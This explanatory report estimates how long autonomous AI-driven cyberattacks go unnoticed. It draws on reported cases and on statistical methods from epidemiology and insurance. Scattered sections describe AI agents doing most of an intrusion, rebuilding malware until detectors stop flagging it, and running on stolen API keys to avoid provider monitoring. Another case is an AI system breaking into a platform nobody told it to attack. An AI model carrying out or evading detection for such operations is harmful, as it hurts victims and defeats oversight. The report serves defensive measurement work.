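# How long autonomous AI misuse could run before anyone notices

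## What it means for an AI operation to run unnoticed

Autonomous AI misuse is the use of an AI system to carry out a harmful operation, such as breaking into a company's network and stealing its data, with little step-by-step direction from the person who started it. AI companies and security firms have published accounts of such operations since 2025. These accounts cover only operations that were caught, so estimating how common the practice is requires reasoning about the ones that were missed.

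The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, stated in February 2026 that general-purpose AI systems "have not been reported" to carry out a real cyberattack from start to finish. The lack of reports could mean that no such attack had happened, or that nobody had noticed one. Nine months later Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, described a case that Google's analysts believe was the first of its kind. This report shows that such attacks had begun by then, but not whether any were already under way in February.

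As of December 2026, security teams have reported attacks that AI systems ran largely or wholly by themselves. It is still unclear how many such attacks are missing from the reports, and which kinds nobody has reported yet.

### Operations, misuse and intrusions

An *operation* is one connected course of harmful activity by one actor or AI system, from its first harmful act to its end. For a break-in, that act is normally the first unauthorised entry. Renting servers or writing malicious software beforehand is preparation and not part of the operation.

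The number of operations counted depends heavily on the unit chosen. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group, labelled GTG-1002, that used Anthropic's Claude models to attack roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. That is one operation with many targets, but the activity of criminal networks is harder to divide into operations. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, used their own tools, yet Anthropic judged them to be parts of a single operation. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. This activity could be counted as one case, several, or hundreds.

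*Autonomous AI misuse* is a harmful operation that a person starts and in which an AI system chooses and carries out most steps without a person directing each one. An *unintended AI intrusion* is a break-in by an AI system that nobody told to attack that target, such as the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI called an unintended by-product of testing its own models. The two need separate counts because they are discovered differently, since a laboratory can review the logs of its own test, while a criminal has good reason to leave no logs.

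### Degrees of autonomy

Attackers have used AI in ways that range from asking it for advice to leaving it to work for days. The table adapts the range Anthropic set out in September 2026.

| Degree | What the person does | What the AI system does | Autonomous AI misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | Carries out the attack | Answers questions, writes malware or fake login pages | No |
| Directed | Chooses each target and steers the work | Runs commands on victims' machines, collects passwords, copies data | Borderline |
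| Supervised | Chooses targets, approves a few key steps | Plans and carries out most of the attack | Yes |
| Run without a person | Starts the system | Carries the attack through from start to finish | Yes |

GTG-1002 belongs in the supervised row, even though Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and breaking in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also decided when the AI could use stolen passwords and which data to take.

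A single operation can be automated in some parts and directed by people in others. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic tracked in 2026 made each targeting decision itself, but its scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and emptied victims' cloud storage with nobody involved. Across its 2026 cases, Anthropic found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing what came back.

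Other papers define autonomy differently. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) uses "autonomous cyber weapon" only for state-authorised systems that select their own targets and actions without real-time human approval of each engagement. It excludes three incidents because a person authorised each action. GTG-1002 would not qualify either, because its operators picked the targets. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) and *CAI Fluency* (2025) use a six-level scale borrowed from self-driving cars, from Level 0, with no tools at all, to Level 5, where a system handles every security task in all conditions without a human. Both papers call Level 5 aspirational, but Level 3 already covers complete attack sequences in specific, well-defined scenarios. "Fully autonomous hacking AI does not exist" and "an AI ran this attack alone" can therefore both be true, and a claim that something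 is the first of its kind means little without knowing which definition it uses.

Most misuse that providers catch is less autonomous than the cases that make headlines. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69 percent had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5 percent had used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a network.

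More autonomy does not automatically make an operation harder to notice. According to Otto, Google's analysts found that fully automated tools leave traces that are easy to notice. The Russian group, however, used its agents to avoid detection. They checked whether security products were flagging the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it was no longer flagged.

### When an operation counts as noticed

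"Noticed" can refer to at least six different moments. An invented case shows how far apart they can fall.

On 1 March someone sets an AI agent to work against a furniture wholesaler, and that day it breaks in and starts copying customer records. The agent runs on a commercial AI model, paid for with an API key (a code that lets software use a paid service) stolen from a design studio. On 20 March the AI provider detects that the studio's account is being used for hacking and closes it, without learning who the victim is, and the attacker switches to another stolen key. In April the wholesaler's customers complain about forged invoices. At the end of May a contractor finds and closes the intruder's back door. Weeks later an analyst reading the logs notices that commands arrived faster than anyone could type. The police name a suspect in October, and the wholesaler tells the public in November.

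| Moment | Date | Days since first harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| The AI provider flags an account | 20 March | 19 |
| The victim sees damage | 12 April | 42 |
| The victim finds an intruder | 30 May | 90 |
| Someone recognises that an AI did it | 15 July | 136 |
| Investigators identify the actor | 1 October | 214 |
| The public learns of it | 10 November | 254 |

Any of the six figures could correctly be given as how long the operation ran unnoticed, yet the longest is thirteen times the shortest. By default, we use *detection delay* to mean the time from the first harmful act until anyone outside the operation recognises harmful activity, even if they don't know who is behind it or that an AI is involved. Here, that is 19 days. Where we mean a different end point, we name it. Security firms more often publish *dwell time*, the time an intruder is inside a network before being detected,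 which was 90 days for the wholesaler.

Even when an operation is detected quickly, the harm can continue. The wholesaler kept losing records for ten weeks after the provider closed the account.

The order of the moments can also vary from case to case. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) told the public about a break-in by AI agents. OpenAI realised four days later that the agents were its own, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). In the GTG-1002 case, the provider, Anthropic, was first to detect the activity, in mid-September 2025. It investigated for ten days and published its report in November. The report gives no date for the first break-in, so the detection delay is unknown.

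Some of these moments may never come. Extortionists have to tell their victims what they have taken, but spies try to stay hidden. The Russian group suppressed read receipts on hijacked WhatsApp accounts so that the owners would not notice it exporting their conversations. Published cases therefore probably lean towards crimes that the criminals have to reveal to their victims.

AI providers are in some ways better placed to notice misuse. Anthropic has caught influence campaigns, which use fake accounts and news sites to sway opinion, while their operators were still building them and had not yet published anything. But a provider sees only the use of its own models, and no provider is watching someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines. Stolen keys also make misuse harder to detect, because the traffic is mixed with that of the rightful owners. One hacktivist ran a campaign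 for a month entirely on other people's keys. Outsiders sometimes discover an operation by luck. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google's researchers came across the automated hacking system on an exposed server.

A count of AI operations depends most on when someone recognises the AI, and that moment is easy to miss. Defenders commonly describe attacks with ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques maintained by the non-profit MITRE. Guru and colleagues found in June 2026 that the catalogue had no identifiers for an AI system chaining the stages of an attack together or deciding on its own to change course. GTG-1002 used 30 catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of the medium-risk actors in the researchers' data. MITRE's own entry on the campaign lists the group's access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but most of the rest is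 familiar, such as scanning, password theft and a back-door account. An investigator who never saw the AI provider's records could describe such a break-in accurately but attribute it to people, in which case the operation would be noticed but not counted as an AI attack.

### Zero-days

A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so has had zero days to fix. An attacker who finds one can use it even against a victim who installs every update. Once the maker publishes a fix, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, although people who are slow to update remain exposed.

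Zero-days help attackers stay hidden, and they are also a well-studied example of a long-kept secret that others eventually discover. The *zero-day lifetime* is the time from a flaw's first private discovery to its public disclosure.

AI systems now search for these flaws. One group that Anthropic tracked had a workflow that produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month for the operators' private collection. According to Otto, Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and a monthly average of eight in 2025. The count includes only flaws that someone noticed attackers using, so the rise could come from more attacks, better detection, or both.

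### Base rates, averages and long tails

The *base rate* is how often operations of a given kind begin, noticed or not. No list of incidents gives it directly. For example, the 832 accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues are a subset of those Anthropic banned, chosen because the company had enough detail about them, and Anthropic could ban only accounts it had noticed. Getting from such a number to a base rate requires the *share noticed so far*, the fraction of all operations begun so far that someone has noticed.

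That share depends on how long detection takes, which a single average describes badly. In an invented set of ten operations, detection takes 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 16, 30, 60, 164 and 700 days. The *median*, the value with half the cases on either side, is 14 days. The *mean*, the total divided by ten, is 100 days. Without the slowest case, the median falls only slightly, to 12 days, while the mean falls to 33.

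Which one to use depends on the question. The median describes a typical case. For the number of operations that are unnoticed at any given moment, the mean is the right figure, because under steady conditions

operations unnoticed at a given moment = base rate × mean detection delay.

If a new operation begins every three days and the mean delay is 100 days, about 33 operations are unnoticed at any time, though some may already have ended. Using the median delay instead of the mean would underestimate this number at fewer than five.

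A curve showing the share of operations still unnoticed t days after their first harmful act, S(t), gives more information than the median or the mean. It starts at 100 percent and can only fall. For the ten invented cases, it is 70 percent after a week, 30 percent after a month and 10 percent after a year. The median is the time at which the curve falls past 50 percent, and the mean is the area under the curve.

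Two curves can have the same median but differ widely in how many operations go unnoticed for a long time. If every unnoticed operation has the same chance of discovery each day, however long it has been running, and the median is 14 days, then S(t) halves every 14 days. The curve S(t) = 14 / (14 + t) also has a median of 14 days, but it stays higher than the first curve after that.

| Time since first harmful act | Still unnoticed, constant daily chance | Still unnoticed, long tail |
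|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 50% | 50% |
| 90 days | 1.2% | 13.5% |
| 365 days | about 1 in 70 million | 3.7% |

The right-hand column has a *long tail*, meaning that a small share of cases lasts far longer than the typical one. This happens when some operations are better hidden than others, because the poorly hidden ones are discovered early, leaving the rest. Under the long-tailed curve, an operation that has gone 90 days without discovery has a better than even chance of going another 90. With a constant daily risk of discovery, that chance is about 1 in 86, the same as on its first day.

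The two curves nearly agree over the first few weeks, so they are hard to distinguish using data on quick discoveries. Some operations may never be noticed. If this *never-noticed share* is, say, 5 percent, the curve levels off at 5 percent instead of falling to zero. The mean detection delay is then infinite, although the median is still a finite number of days.

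## What can be inferred when nothing has been reported

Taking the lack of reported start-to-finish AI cyberattacks in February 2026 as a sign that none had happened was an *argument from silence*.

People often infer that something has not happened because they have not heard about it, with mixed results. A column in the Illinois Times gives the example of a sports fan who worries that a team will trade its star player. If the fan has heard nothing, the player is probably still there. But when the columnist told a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen greatly over two decades, the friend confidently denied it, saying he would have heard about it by now. News outlets had given the fall little coverage.

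### The premises

For AI operations of some particular kind, the full argument runs as follows:

1. If such an operation had begun, someone would have come across it.
2. That person would have recognised what it was.
3. Enough time has passed for this to happen.
4. The person would have made it public.
5. The news would have reached whoever is drawing the conclusion.
6. No such news has arrived.

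Therefore, no such operation has begun.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg proposed similar conditions: a source that covers the subject reliably, enough time for it to do so, no report from that source, and a listener who would pick up a report if there were one. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) adopts and develops these conditions. It adds that evidence often passes through a chain of sources, as when reporters in the field supply a global news agency, which supplies national ones.

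In practice, none of these conditions is certain to hold. Each has some probability of holding, given that the earlier ones held, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of a report. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that someone comes across an operation in time, and the same chance at each later step that someone recognises it, that someone makes it public, and that the news reaches the reader. The reader would then hear of only 41 percent of operations.

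If even one step in a chain of detection rarely succeeds, the absence of reports is very weak evidence that nothing has happened. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) models such a chain for polio in Nigeria. Surveillance for paralysis detects an infected child only if the infection causes paralysis, a clinic reports the case, staff collect adequate stool samples and the laboratory finds the virus. In the model, clinics report about 90 percent of paralysis cases and the laboratory test finds the virus 97 percent of the time. But only about 1 infection in 200 causes paralysis, so this route catches fewer than 1 infection in 200.

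### Bayes' rule applied to silence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which silence should change someone's mind. In its odds form, for a hypothesis H such as "a criminal group has begun using AI agents to break into hospitals", it is

odds of H after silence = odds of H before × P(silence if H is true) / P(silence if H is false).

Suppose someone thinks H is as likely as not, and that nobody would report such a group if it didn't exist. If there was an 80 percent chance of a report by now had H been true, then the chance of no report is 20 percent if H is true and 100 percent if H is false. Without a report, the odds of H fall from 1:1 to 1:5, and its probability falls from 50 to 17 percent. If the chance of a report was only 10 percent, the chance of no report if H is true is 90 percent, and the probability of H falls only to 47 percent.

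A year without reports can be good evidence against a wave of operations but almost no evidence against a single one. If each operation has a 10 percent chance of being reported, the chance of hearing nothing is 90 percent for one operation but about 4 percent (0.9^30) for 30 independent operations.

### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

A popular maxim holds that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces it to an 1895 dispute about boulders in England that did not match the local rock. Henry Howorth, who had suggested that Danish pirates brought some of them as anchors, asked why there was no ridge of debris if a glacier had carried them. Thomas Sheppard replied with the maxim, which he credited to the geologist Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from missing evidence, writing that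 if the sea had once covered the land, it should have left traces in innumerable places, and there were very few.

The maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is wrong if taken literally. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that a failed search lowers the probability of a hypothesis under three assumptions: the searcher was not already certain of the hypothesis, the evidence sought is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the searcher takes account of everything else known. The probability before a search is an average of the probabilities after finding evidence and after finding none, so if finding evidence would raise the probability, finding none must lower it.

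Finding no evidence of something sometimes makes it only slightly less likely. Brewer recounts the philosopher Elliott Sober's explanation that the maxim "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" survives because evidence was often unlikely to turn up anyway, and treating a very small difference as none seems harmless. Palaeontologists who found no recent coelacanth fossils thought the fish had died out in the Cretaceous period, until someone caught a live one off South Africa in 1938.

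Brewer thinks this probabilistic account overlooks how an argument from silence can prompt further research. Some geologists infer from the absence of certain rocks that plate tectonics began late in the Earth's history, although traces that old may not have survived. Brewer defends these geologists because taking the absence seriously leads others to ask what could have destroyed the rocks, or whether they had to form at all. That is a reason to investigate, but it does not make the late date more probable. *Revisiting the Argument from Silence* describes Lange's more cautious view that an argument from silence is only ever suggestive and must be judged on its own details.

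In January 1994 Britain's Chief Medical Officer said there was "no evidence whatever" that BSE, or mad cow disease, caused the human brain disease CJD. Cummings (2015), in *The Use of "No Evidence" Statements in Public Health*, points out that such statements were true but misleading in the early years of the epidemic. Diseases of this type can take decades to produce symptoms, so no one could have expected human cases yet. In March 1996 the government told Parliament that BSE had passed to humans.

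In 1987 researchers had concluded, also from a lack of evidence, that people do not catch scrapie, a sheep disease related to BSE. Cummings considers that inference sound because the researchers had studied CJD in France for 15 years and reviewed the world literature. Their conclusion then became a basis for assessing the risk from BSE, which was only months old and had no comparable record of observations.

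### The rule of three

Suppose that operations begin independently at a steady average rate of λ per month and that someone notices each one at once. The chance of seeing none in n months is e^(−λn). This chance is 5 percent when λn = −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, so

upper 95% bound on the rate ≈ 3/n.

Twelve months without a report give an upper bound of 0.25 operations a month, or three a year, because any higher rate would have produced such a silence less than 5 percent of the time. If operations are noticed instantly, a silent year means that none began that year. The bound of three applies to the underlying rate, so up to three might still be expected next year.

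The same calculation works for patients or trials in place of months, and doctors use it for harms they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons whose records show no complications, for samples of more than 30. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss an example in which 167 patients receive a new X-ray dye and none has a serious reaction. The rule puts the risk at no more than 1.8 percent. But the old dye caused serious reactions in only 15 of every 10,000 patients, and at that rate there is about a 78 percent chance that none of 167 patients would react, so the clean record hardly helps a doctor choose between the two dyes.

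An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. The newborn daughter of one of these three statisticians was the first to test positive for certain rare disorders in a trial screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule's upper bound as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8 percent chance that she was ill. Using an estimate that also drew on expert knowledge of the test gave 5.3 percent. The higher false-positive rate was a cautious assumption about the test, but it made her illness look less likely.

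### Effective exposure

Operations that take time to notice weaken the rule of three. Someone watching for T months has had the whole period to notice an operation that began on the first day, but almost no time to notice one that began yesterday. The *effective exposure* is the number of months of instant noticing that would give the same chance of silence. In terms of S(u), the share of operations still unnoticed after u months, it is

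effective exposure = T − (area under S(u) from 0 to T).

Insurers face the same problem with accidents that customers have not yet claimed for. *A Marked Cox Model for IBNR Claims* (2015) proves that the rate of reported claims is the rate at which claims arise multiplied by the probability that a report has arrived by the date of the count. Adding up that probability over the period gives the effective exposure.

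For a concrete formula, let q be the never-noticed share, and let the delays of the rest be exponential with mean m, which means a constant daily chance of discovery. Then S(u) = q + (1 − q)e^(−u/m), and

effective exposure = (1 − q)[T − m(1 − e^(−T/m))].

If nothing is reported for a year (T = 12), the mean delay before an operation is noticed is 12 months, and every operation is eventually noticed, then the effective exposure is 12/e, or 4.4 months. The upper bound on the rate is 3/4.4, or 0.68 operations a month, so a year without reports is consistent with up to about 8 operations having begun in that year, compared with 3 if operations were noticed instantly. If half of all operations are never noticed, the upper bound doubles to about 16.

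All the delays and never-noticed shares in this example and the table are invented.

| Mean delay | Effective exposure of a silent year, q = 0 | Upper bound on operations begun, q = 0 | Upper bound, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 3 | 6 |
| 1 month | 11 months | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 12 months | 4.4 months | 8 | 16 |
| 36 months | 1.8 months | 20 | 40 |

These bounds are average numbers of operations at the highest rate consistent with no reports. Counting actual operations gives a similar result. With a 12-month mean delay and q = 0, an operation that began at a random point in the year has a 63 percent chance of still being unnoticed at the end of the year. The chance that every operation is still unnoticed is about 6 percent if there were six and 4 percent if there were seven.

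If the rate at which operations start is known, a lack of reports gives no further information about the number of hidden operations. *Prediction in a non-homogeneous Poisson cluster model* (2013), another insurance paper, shows that the numbers of reported and not-yet-reported claims are independent when claims arise at random with a known rate. At one operation a month and a mean delay of 12 months, an observer should expect 7.6 unnoticed operations after the first year, whether there were no reports that year or ten. When the rate is unknown, as it is for AI operations, a lack of reports lowers the estimate of hidden operations only because it lowers the estimate of the rate.

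### When the number of operations is growing

The analysis so far assumes that new operations begin at a constant rate. If the rate is rising, recent operations make up more of the total, and they have had the least time to be discovered.

Let the number of new operations per month grow in proportion to e^(rt). Once this has gone on for a long time, the fraction of all operations that began about s months ago is proportional to e^(−rs). Someone has noticed a share (1 − q)(1 − e^(−s/m)) of those. Averaging over all ages gives the long-run share noticed so far:

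(1 − q) × ∫ r e^(−rs)(1 − e^(−s/m)) ds = (1 − q)/(1 + rm),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. If operations double every six months, r is ln 2/6, or 0.116 per month. With m = 12 and q = 0, the long-run share is 1/(1 + 1.39), or 42 percent. More than half of all operations are still unnoticed at any moment, even though someone eventually notices every one.

If the first operation could only have begun T months ago, the share is

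(1 − q)[1 − r(e^(rT) − e^(−T/m)) / ((r + 1/m)(e^(rT) − 1))].

The table compares this with a constant rate, again for m = 12 and q = 0.

| Time since operations became possible | Share noticed, constant rate | Share noticed, doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 21% | 19% |
| 12 months | 37% | 30% |
| 24 months | 57% | 39% |
| 36 months | 68% | 41% |
| Long run | 100% | 42% |

If operations begin at a constant rate, observers gradually catch up with the backlog of unnoticed ones, but they never do if the rate keeps growing exponentially. The upper bound on the number of operations in a period without reports is 3 divided by the share noticed. A first year without reports is therefore compatible with up to about 10 operations under exponential growth, compared with 8 at a constant rate.

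Epidemiologists use the same correction early in an outbreak, when many patients who will die have not died yet. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* (Britton and Scalia Tomba, 2019) derives the general formula and shows that the correction factor for exponential delays is 1 + rm, where r is the growth rate and m is the mean delay. In its Ebola example, cases double every 20 days and death follows notification by nine days on average, so dividing deaths by cases underestimates the fatality rate by about 24 percent.

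The correction did well on data from the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong. *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* applied it to the numbers available on 27 March and estimated a fatality rate of 18.1 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 10.5 to 28.1. The final figure was 17.2 percent. But the correction had two advantages there that it would lack for hidden AI operations: doctors knew roughly how long SARS patients took to die, and deaths among confirmed patients were hard to miss.

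Reports can show how fast misuse is growing even when the total is unknown. If a constant share of operations is noticed, the number noticed grows at the same rate as the total. This method overestimates growth if detection is improving, because reports then increase faster than the activity, and it cannot be used when there are no reports.

### When observers miss things or keep quiet

Each formula above assumes that the delay and the never-noticed share describe the people whose silence is at issue. Often they do not.

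A lack of reports is evidence that nothing happened only if someone was looking. Stephens imagines someone in a cabin who wonders whether a bear has come by. If they look outside and see no tracks in the snow, probably none has. If they never look, they won't see tracks whether or not a bear came, so not having seen any is no evidence. Similarly, an AI provider's silence is no evidence about the misuse of downloaded models that people run on their own machines, because the provider doesn't see how those models are used.

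In other cases observers see the activity but do not recognise it. In a Sherlock Holmes story that Stephens also discusses, Holmes infers from a dog's silence in the night that the culprit was someone the dog knew, not a stranger. A stolen API key similarly lets an attacker pass as a known user. For a count of AI operations, q has to include every operation in which nobody ever recognises the AI, even if the victim soon discovers the theft.

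People who know about misuse may also not report it. Stephens extends the cabin example by adding a friend who always covers up bear tracks, so clean snow no longer indicates whether a bear has been there. A company that fears lawsuits, or an intelligence service watching an attacker, can make a lack of reports similarly uninformative.

Someone who relies on public news therefore has to measure the delay until publication. In the previous section's invented example of a furniture wholesaler, the AI provider flagged an account after 19 days, and the public heard about it after 254. A year without reports is compatible with about 3 operations if the mean delay is 19 days, and with about 6 if it is 254 days.

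Polio surveillance in Nigeria provides a test of an argument from silence, because people later learned whether the virus was gone. For 23 months, from August 2014 to June 2016, health workers and laboratories found no wild poliovirus in the country. Nightingale and colleagues estimate that surveillance had only a 5 to 9 percent chance per month of detecting the virus if it was still circulating at a low level in at least one district. Starting from even odds, their model gives an 85 percent probability that the virus was gone.

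If the virus is present and has a roughly 7 percent chance of being detected each month, the chance of 23 months without a detection is 0.93 to the power of 23, or about 19 percent. If the odds that the virus was present were even to start with, this shifts them to about 5.3 to 1 in favour of absence, a probability of about 84 percent.

In July 2016, polio was found in Borno state, in north-eastern Nigeria. The virus had a weak genetic link to one last seen in the region in 2013, which suggests that it had been spreading undetected. Conflict had made parts of the area inaccessible, but the rate of reported paralysis cases did not by itself reveal this gap in surveillance, because most districts in the country were still far above the official target.

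An outcome that a model gives a 15 percent chance is not very surprising. Other forecasts were more confident. Nightingale and colleagues cite a study, using data up to March 2015, which gave a more than 99 percent chance that a case would appear by the end of that year if poliovirus was still present. *A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria* put the probability of elimination in Kano at 91 percent in October 2015, rising to 99 percent if another year passed without a case. The paper treated the 91 percent only as an upper limit for Africa as a whole, and the virus did return elsewhere.

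Certifying that wild polio is gone normally requires three years without a case. *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission* (Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues, 2015) notes that in earlier simple models it took three to four years without a case to reach 95 percent confidence that transmission had stopped, but those models were based on the assumption that doctors detect every case with symptoms. By August 2020, when officials certified Nigeria free of wild polio, the model by Nightingale and colleagues gave a 98 percent probability that the country was free of it.

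### Why silence cannot reveal the never-noticed share

The chance of a year with no reports depends on the base rate, λ, and the never-noticed share, q, only through the product λ(1 − q). With a 12-month mean delay, that chance is about 5 percent for 8 operations a year with q = 0, 16 a year with q = 0.5, or 82 a year with q = 0.9. A longer period without reports cannot show which of these combinations is more likely.

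Even if some events had been reported, their count would not show how many had occurred, because it depends on both the rate of events and the probability that each is reported. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) observes that full reporting is always a valid solution without added assumptions, so any series of reports is consistent with the belief that nothing goes unnoticed. Longer records help little. *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models to underreported disease surveillance counts* (2020) finds that disease models with different reporting probabilities can fit a time series practically equally well.

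The missing information has to come from outside the data. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) describes using either a set of cases known to be completely reported or a *prior* (a probability distribution chosen before seeing the data) based on real knowledge of reporting. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) can use informed priors for both incidence and reporting because outside evidence exists on each. It cites an earlier finding that vague priors on both produce no useful answer. For AI operations, a company could stage harmless break-ins and count how many its defenders catch, but this would cover only the kinds of attack its testers had thought of.

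Without such evidence, the answer depends largely on the prior. In the Nigerian calculation, someone who started with a 20 percent probability that polio was gone would reach 57 percent after the same 23 months, and someone who started at 80 percent would reach 96 percent. Nightingale and colleagues concede that a 50 percent prior might be optimistic if a case had appeared only the month before.

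Choosing a supposedly neutral prior does not avoid the problem. For the 167 patients given the new dye, Winkler and colleagues found that standard "noninformative" priors give upper bounds ranging from almost zero to 1.8 percent. A prior built from the old dye's record gave a bound of 0.11 percent, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

Two analysts who disagree only about q, the share of operations that nobody ever notices, can draw different conclusions from the same lack of reports. Suppose both think it equally likely that operations of some kind never happen or that they begin at a rate of two a month, with a mean delay of 12 months for those that someone eventually notices. Both also think that q is either 0 or 95 percent, but the first analyst gives the higher value a 5 percent chance and the second gives it 50 percent. After a year without reports, the probability that operations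 are happening falls from 50 to 3 percent for the first analyst and to 24 percent for the second.

After five years without a report, the second analyst's probability would fall below 1 percent, because even at the higher value someone notices one operation in twenty. If the higher value were 100 percent instead of 95, the second analyst's probability would level off at 33 percent, no matter how long nothing was reported.

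## Why recorded detection delays mislead

An estimate of how many operations are still unnoticed depends on how long it usually takes someone to notice one. When an activity is new or growing quickly, the average delay in known cases is too short, even if every recorded delay is correct. An operation that goes unnoticed for three years is missing from the records for all that time, so the records contain too large a share of operations that were noticed quickly.

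### Truncation and censoring

Statisticians call this bias *right truncation*. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) warn in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* that it is easy to confuse with *right censoring*. Researchers know that a right-censored case has begun but have not seen it end, whereas a right-truncated case is missing from their data because it would be recorded only once it ended.

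Truncation and censoring can both affect the same operation. On 10 March nobody had noticed the break-in at the invented furniture wholesaler, so a study of detection delays on that day would have had no entry for it, not even an unfinished one, because of truncation. By 1 August investigators knew of the break-in but had not identified the attacker, so the delay until identification was censored. They knew it was at least 153 days, and standard survival methods, such as the Kaplan-Meier estimator, can use that information.

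Researchers can also turn censoring into truncation by discarding unfinished cases. Charniga and colleagues point out that this shortens the estimated delay in the same way. Researchers studying how long it takes to identify attackers would make this mistake if they included only attacks with a named suspect.

The start of an operation can be uncertain too. If a victim keeps logs for 90 days and the intruder already appears in the oldest entry, the detection delay is longer than 90 days by an unknown amount. Recording it as 90 days understates the delay, and this error is separate from truncation.

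### How growth shortens the average

Let new operations begin at a rate proportional to e^(rt), and let the true delays again be exponential with mean m. Among the operations that people notice today, those with a delay of u months began u months ago, when the rate of new operations was lower by a factor of e^(−ru). The probability density of a delay of u is proportional to e^(−u/m). The number noticed today with a delay of u is therefore proportional to

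e^(−ru) × e^(−u/m) = e^(−(r + 1/m)u).

This is another exponential distribution, with a mean of 1/(r + 1/m), so

mean recorded delay = m/(1 + rm).

If the true mean delay is 12 months and the number of operations doubles every six months, the growth rate r is 0.116 per month and the mean recorded delay is 12/2.39, or about 5 months.

Using this shortened delay to correct a count makes the corrected count too low as well. With the true mean of 12 months, the share noticed so far is 42 percent, as in the previous section, so 100 noticed operations imply 239 in total. With the recorded 5 months, the estimate would be 158.

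The size of the bias depends on how much delays vary. Britton and Scalia Tomba show that growth multiplies the density of true delays by e^(−rt), whatever its shape. In their Ebola example, the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes averages 15 days, but tracing cases backwards during the epidemic gives 12.6. The difference is modest because these intervals vary less than exponentially distributed ones. Detection delays with the same shape and a true mean of 12 months would appear to average about 8 months, compared with 5 months for exponentially distributed delays.

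Early research on COVID-19 had the same problem. Three studies of the incubation period, the time from infection to symptoms, used only cases from Wuhan that doctors elsewhere had confirmed before the end of January 2020. This left out people who were already infected but fell ill later, which made the estimates shorter. *BETS* (2020) found that the studies also did not account for the epidemic's growth, and that the two errors did not cancel out.

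In principle, the formula can be reversed to recover the true mean from the recorded mean x:

m = x/(1 − rx).

Applying it requires the growth rate. *Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition* (2026) shows that under steady exponential growth, we can estimate that rate from noticed cases whatever the distribution of delays, as long as the distribution doesn't change over time.

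But when delays are long, small changes in the recorded mean greatly change the reversed formula's estimate of the true mean. With operations doubling every six months, the mean recorded delay cannot exceed 1/r, or 8.7 months, however long the true delays are. A recorded mean of 7 months implies a true mean of 37 months, and a recorded mean of 8 months implies 106. With a few dozen cases, chance alone could easily move the recorded mean by a month.

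Verity, Okell and colleagues faced this uncertainty in *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* (2020), when they estimated the average time from first symptoms to death in COVID-19 patients. They had usable dates for 24 deaths in China from early in the epidemic, when cases were doubling about every five days. After they corrected for this growth, their 95 percent interval for the mean was 15.7 to 49.7 days. It narrowed to 16.9 to 19.2 days when they added nationwide counts of cases and deaths from after the Chinese epidemic had begun to decline.

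### When the kind of attack is new

If a kind of attack first appeared a year ago, no recorded detection delay for it can be longer than a year. The first recorded delays must therefore be short, even if such attacks begin at a constant rate.

If the first operation could have begun T months ago, an operation that took u months to notice is in the records only if it began in the first T − u months, so operations with long delays have fewer possible starting dates. The table compares the average delay for all operations noticed during the first year of a new kind of attack with the average under long-running growth.

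| True mean delay | Recorded mean, first year, constant rate | Recorded mean, long-running growth, doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.9 months | 0.9 months |
| 3 months | 2.1 months | 2.2 months |
| 12 months | 3.4 months | 5.0 months |
| 60 months | 3.9 months | 7.6 months |
| Upper limit, however long the delay | 4.0 months | 8.7 months |

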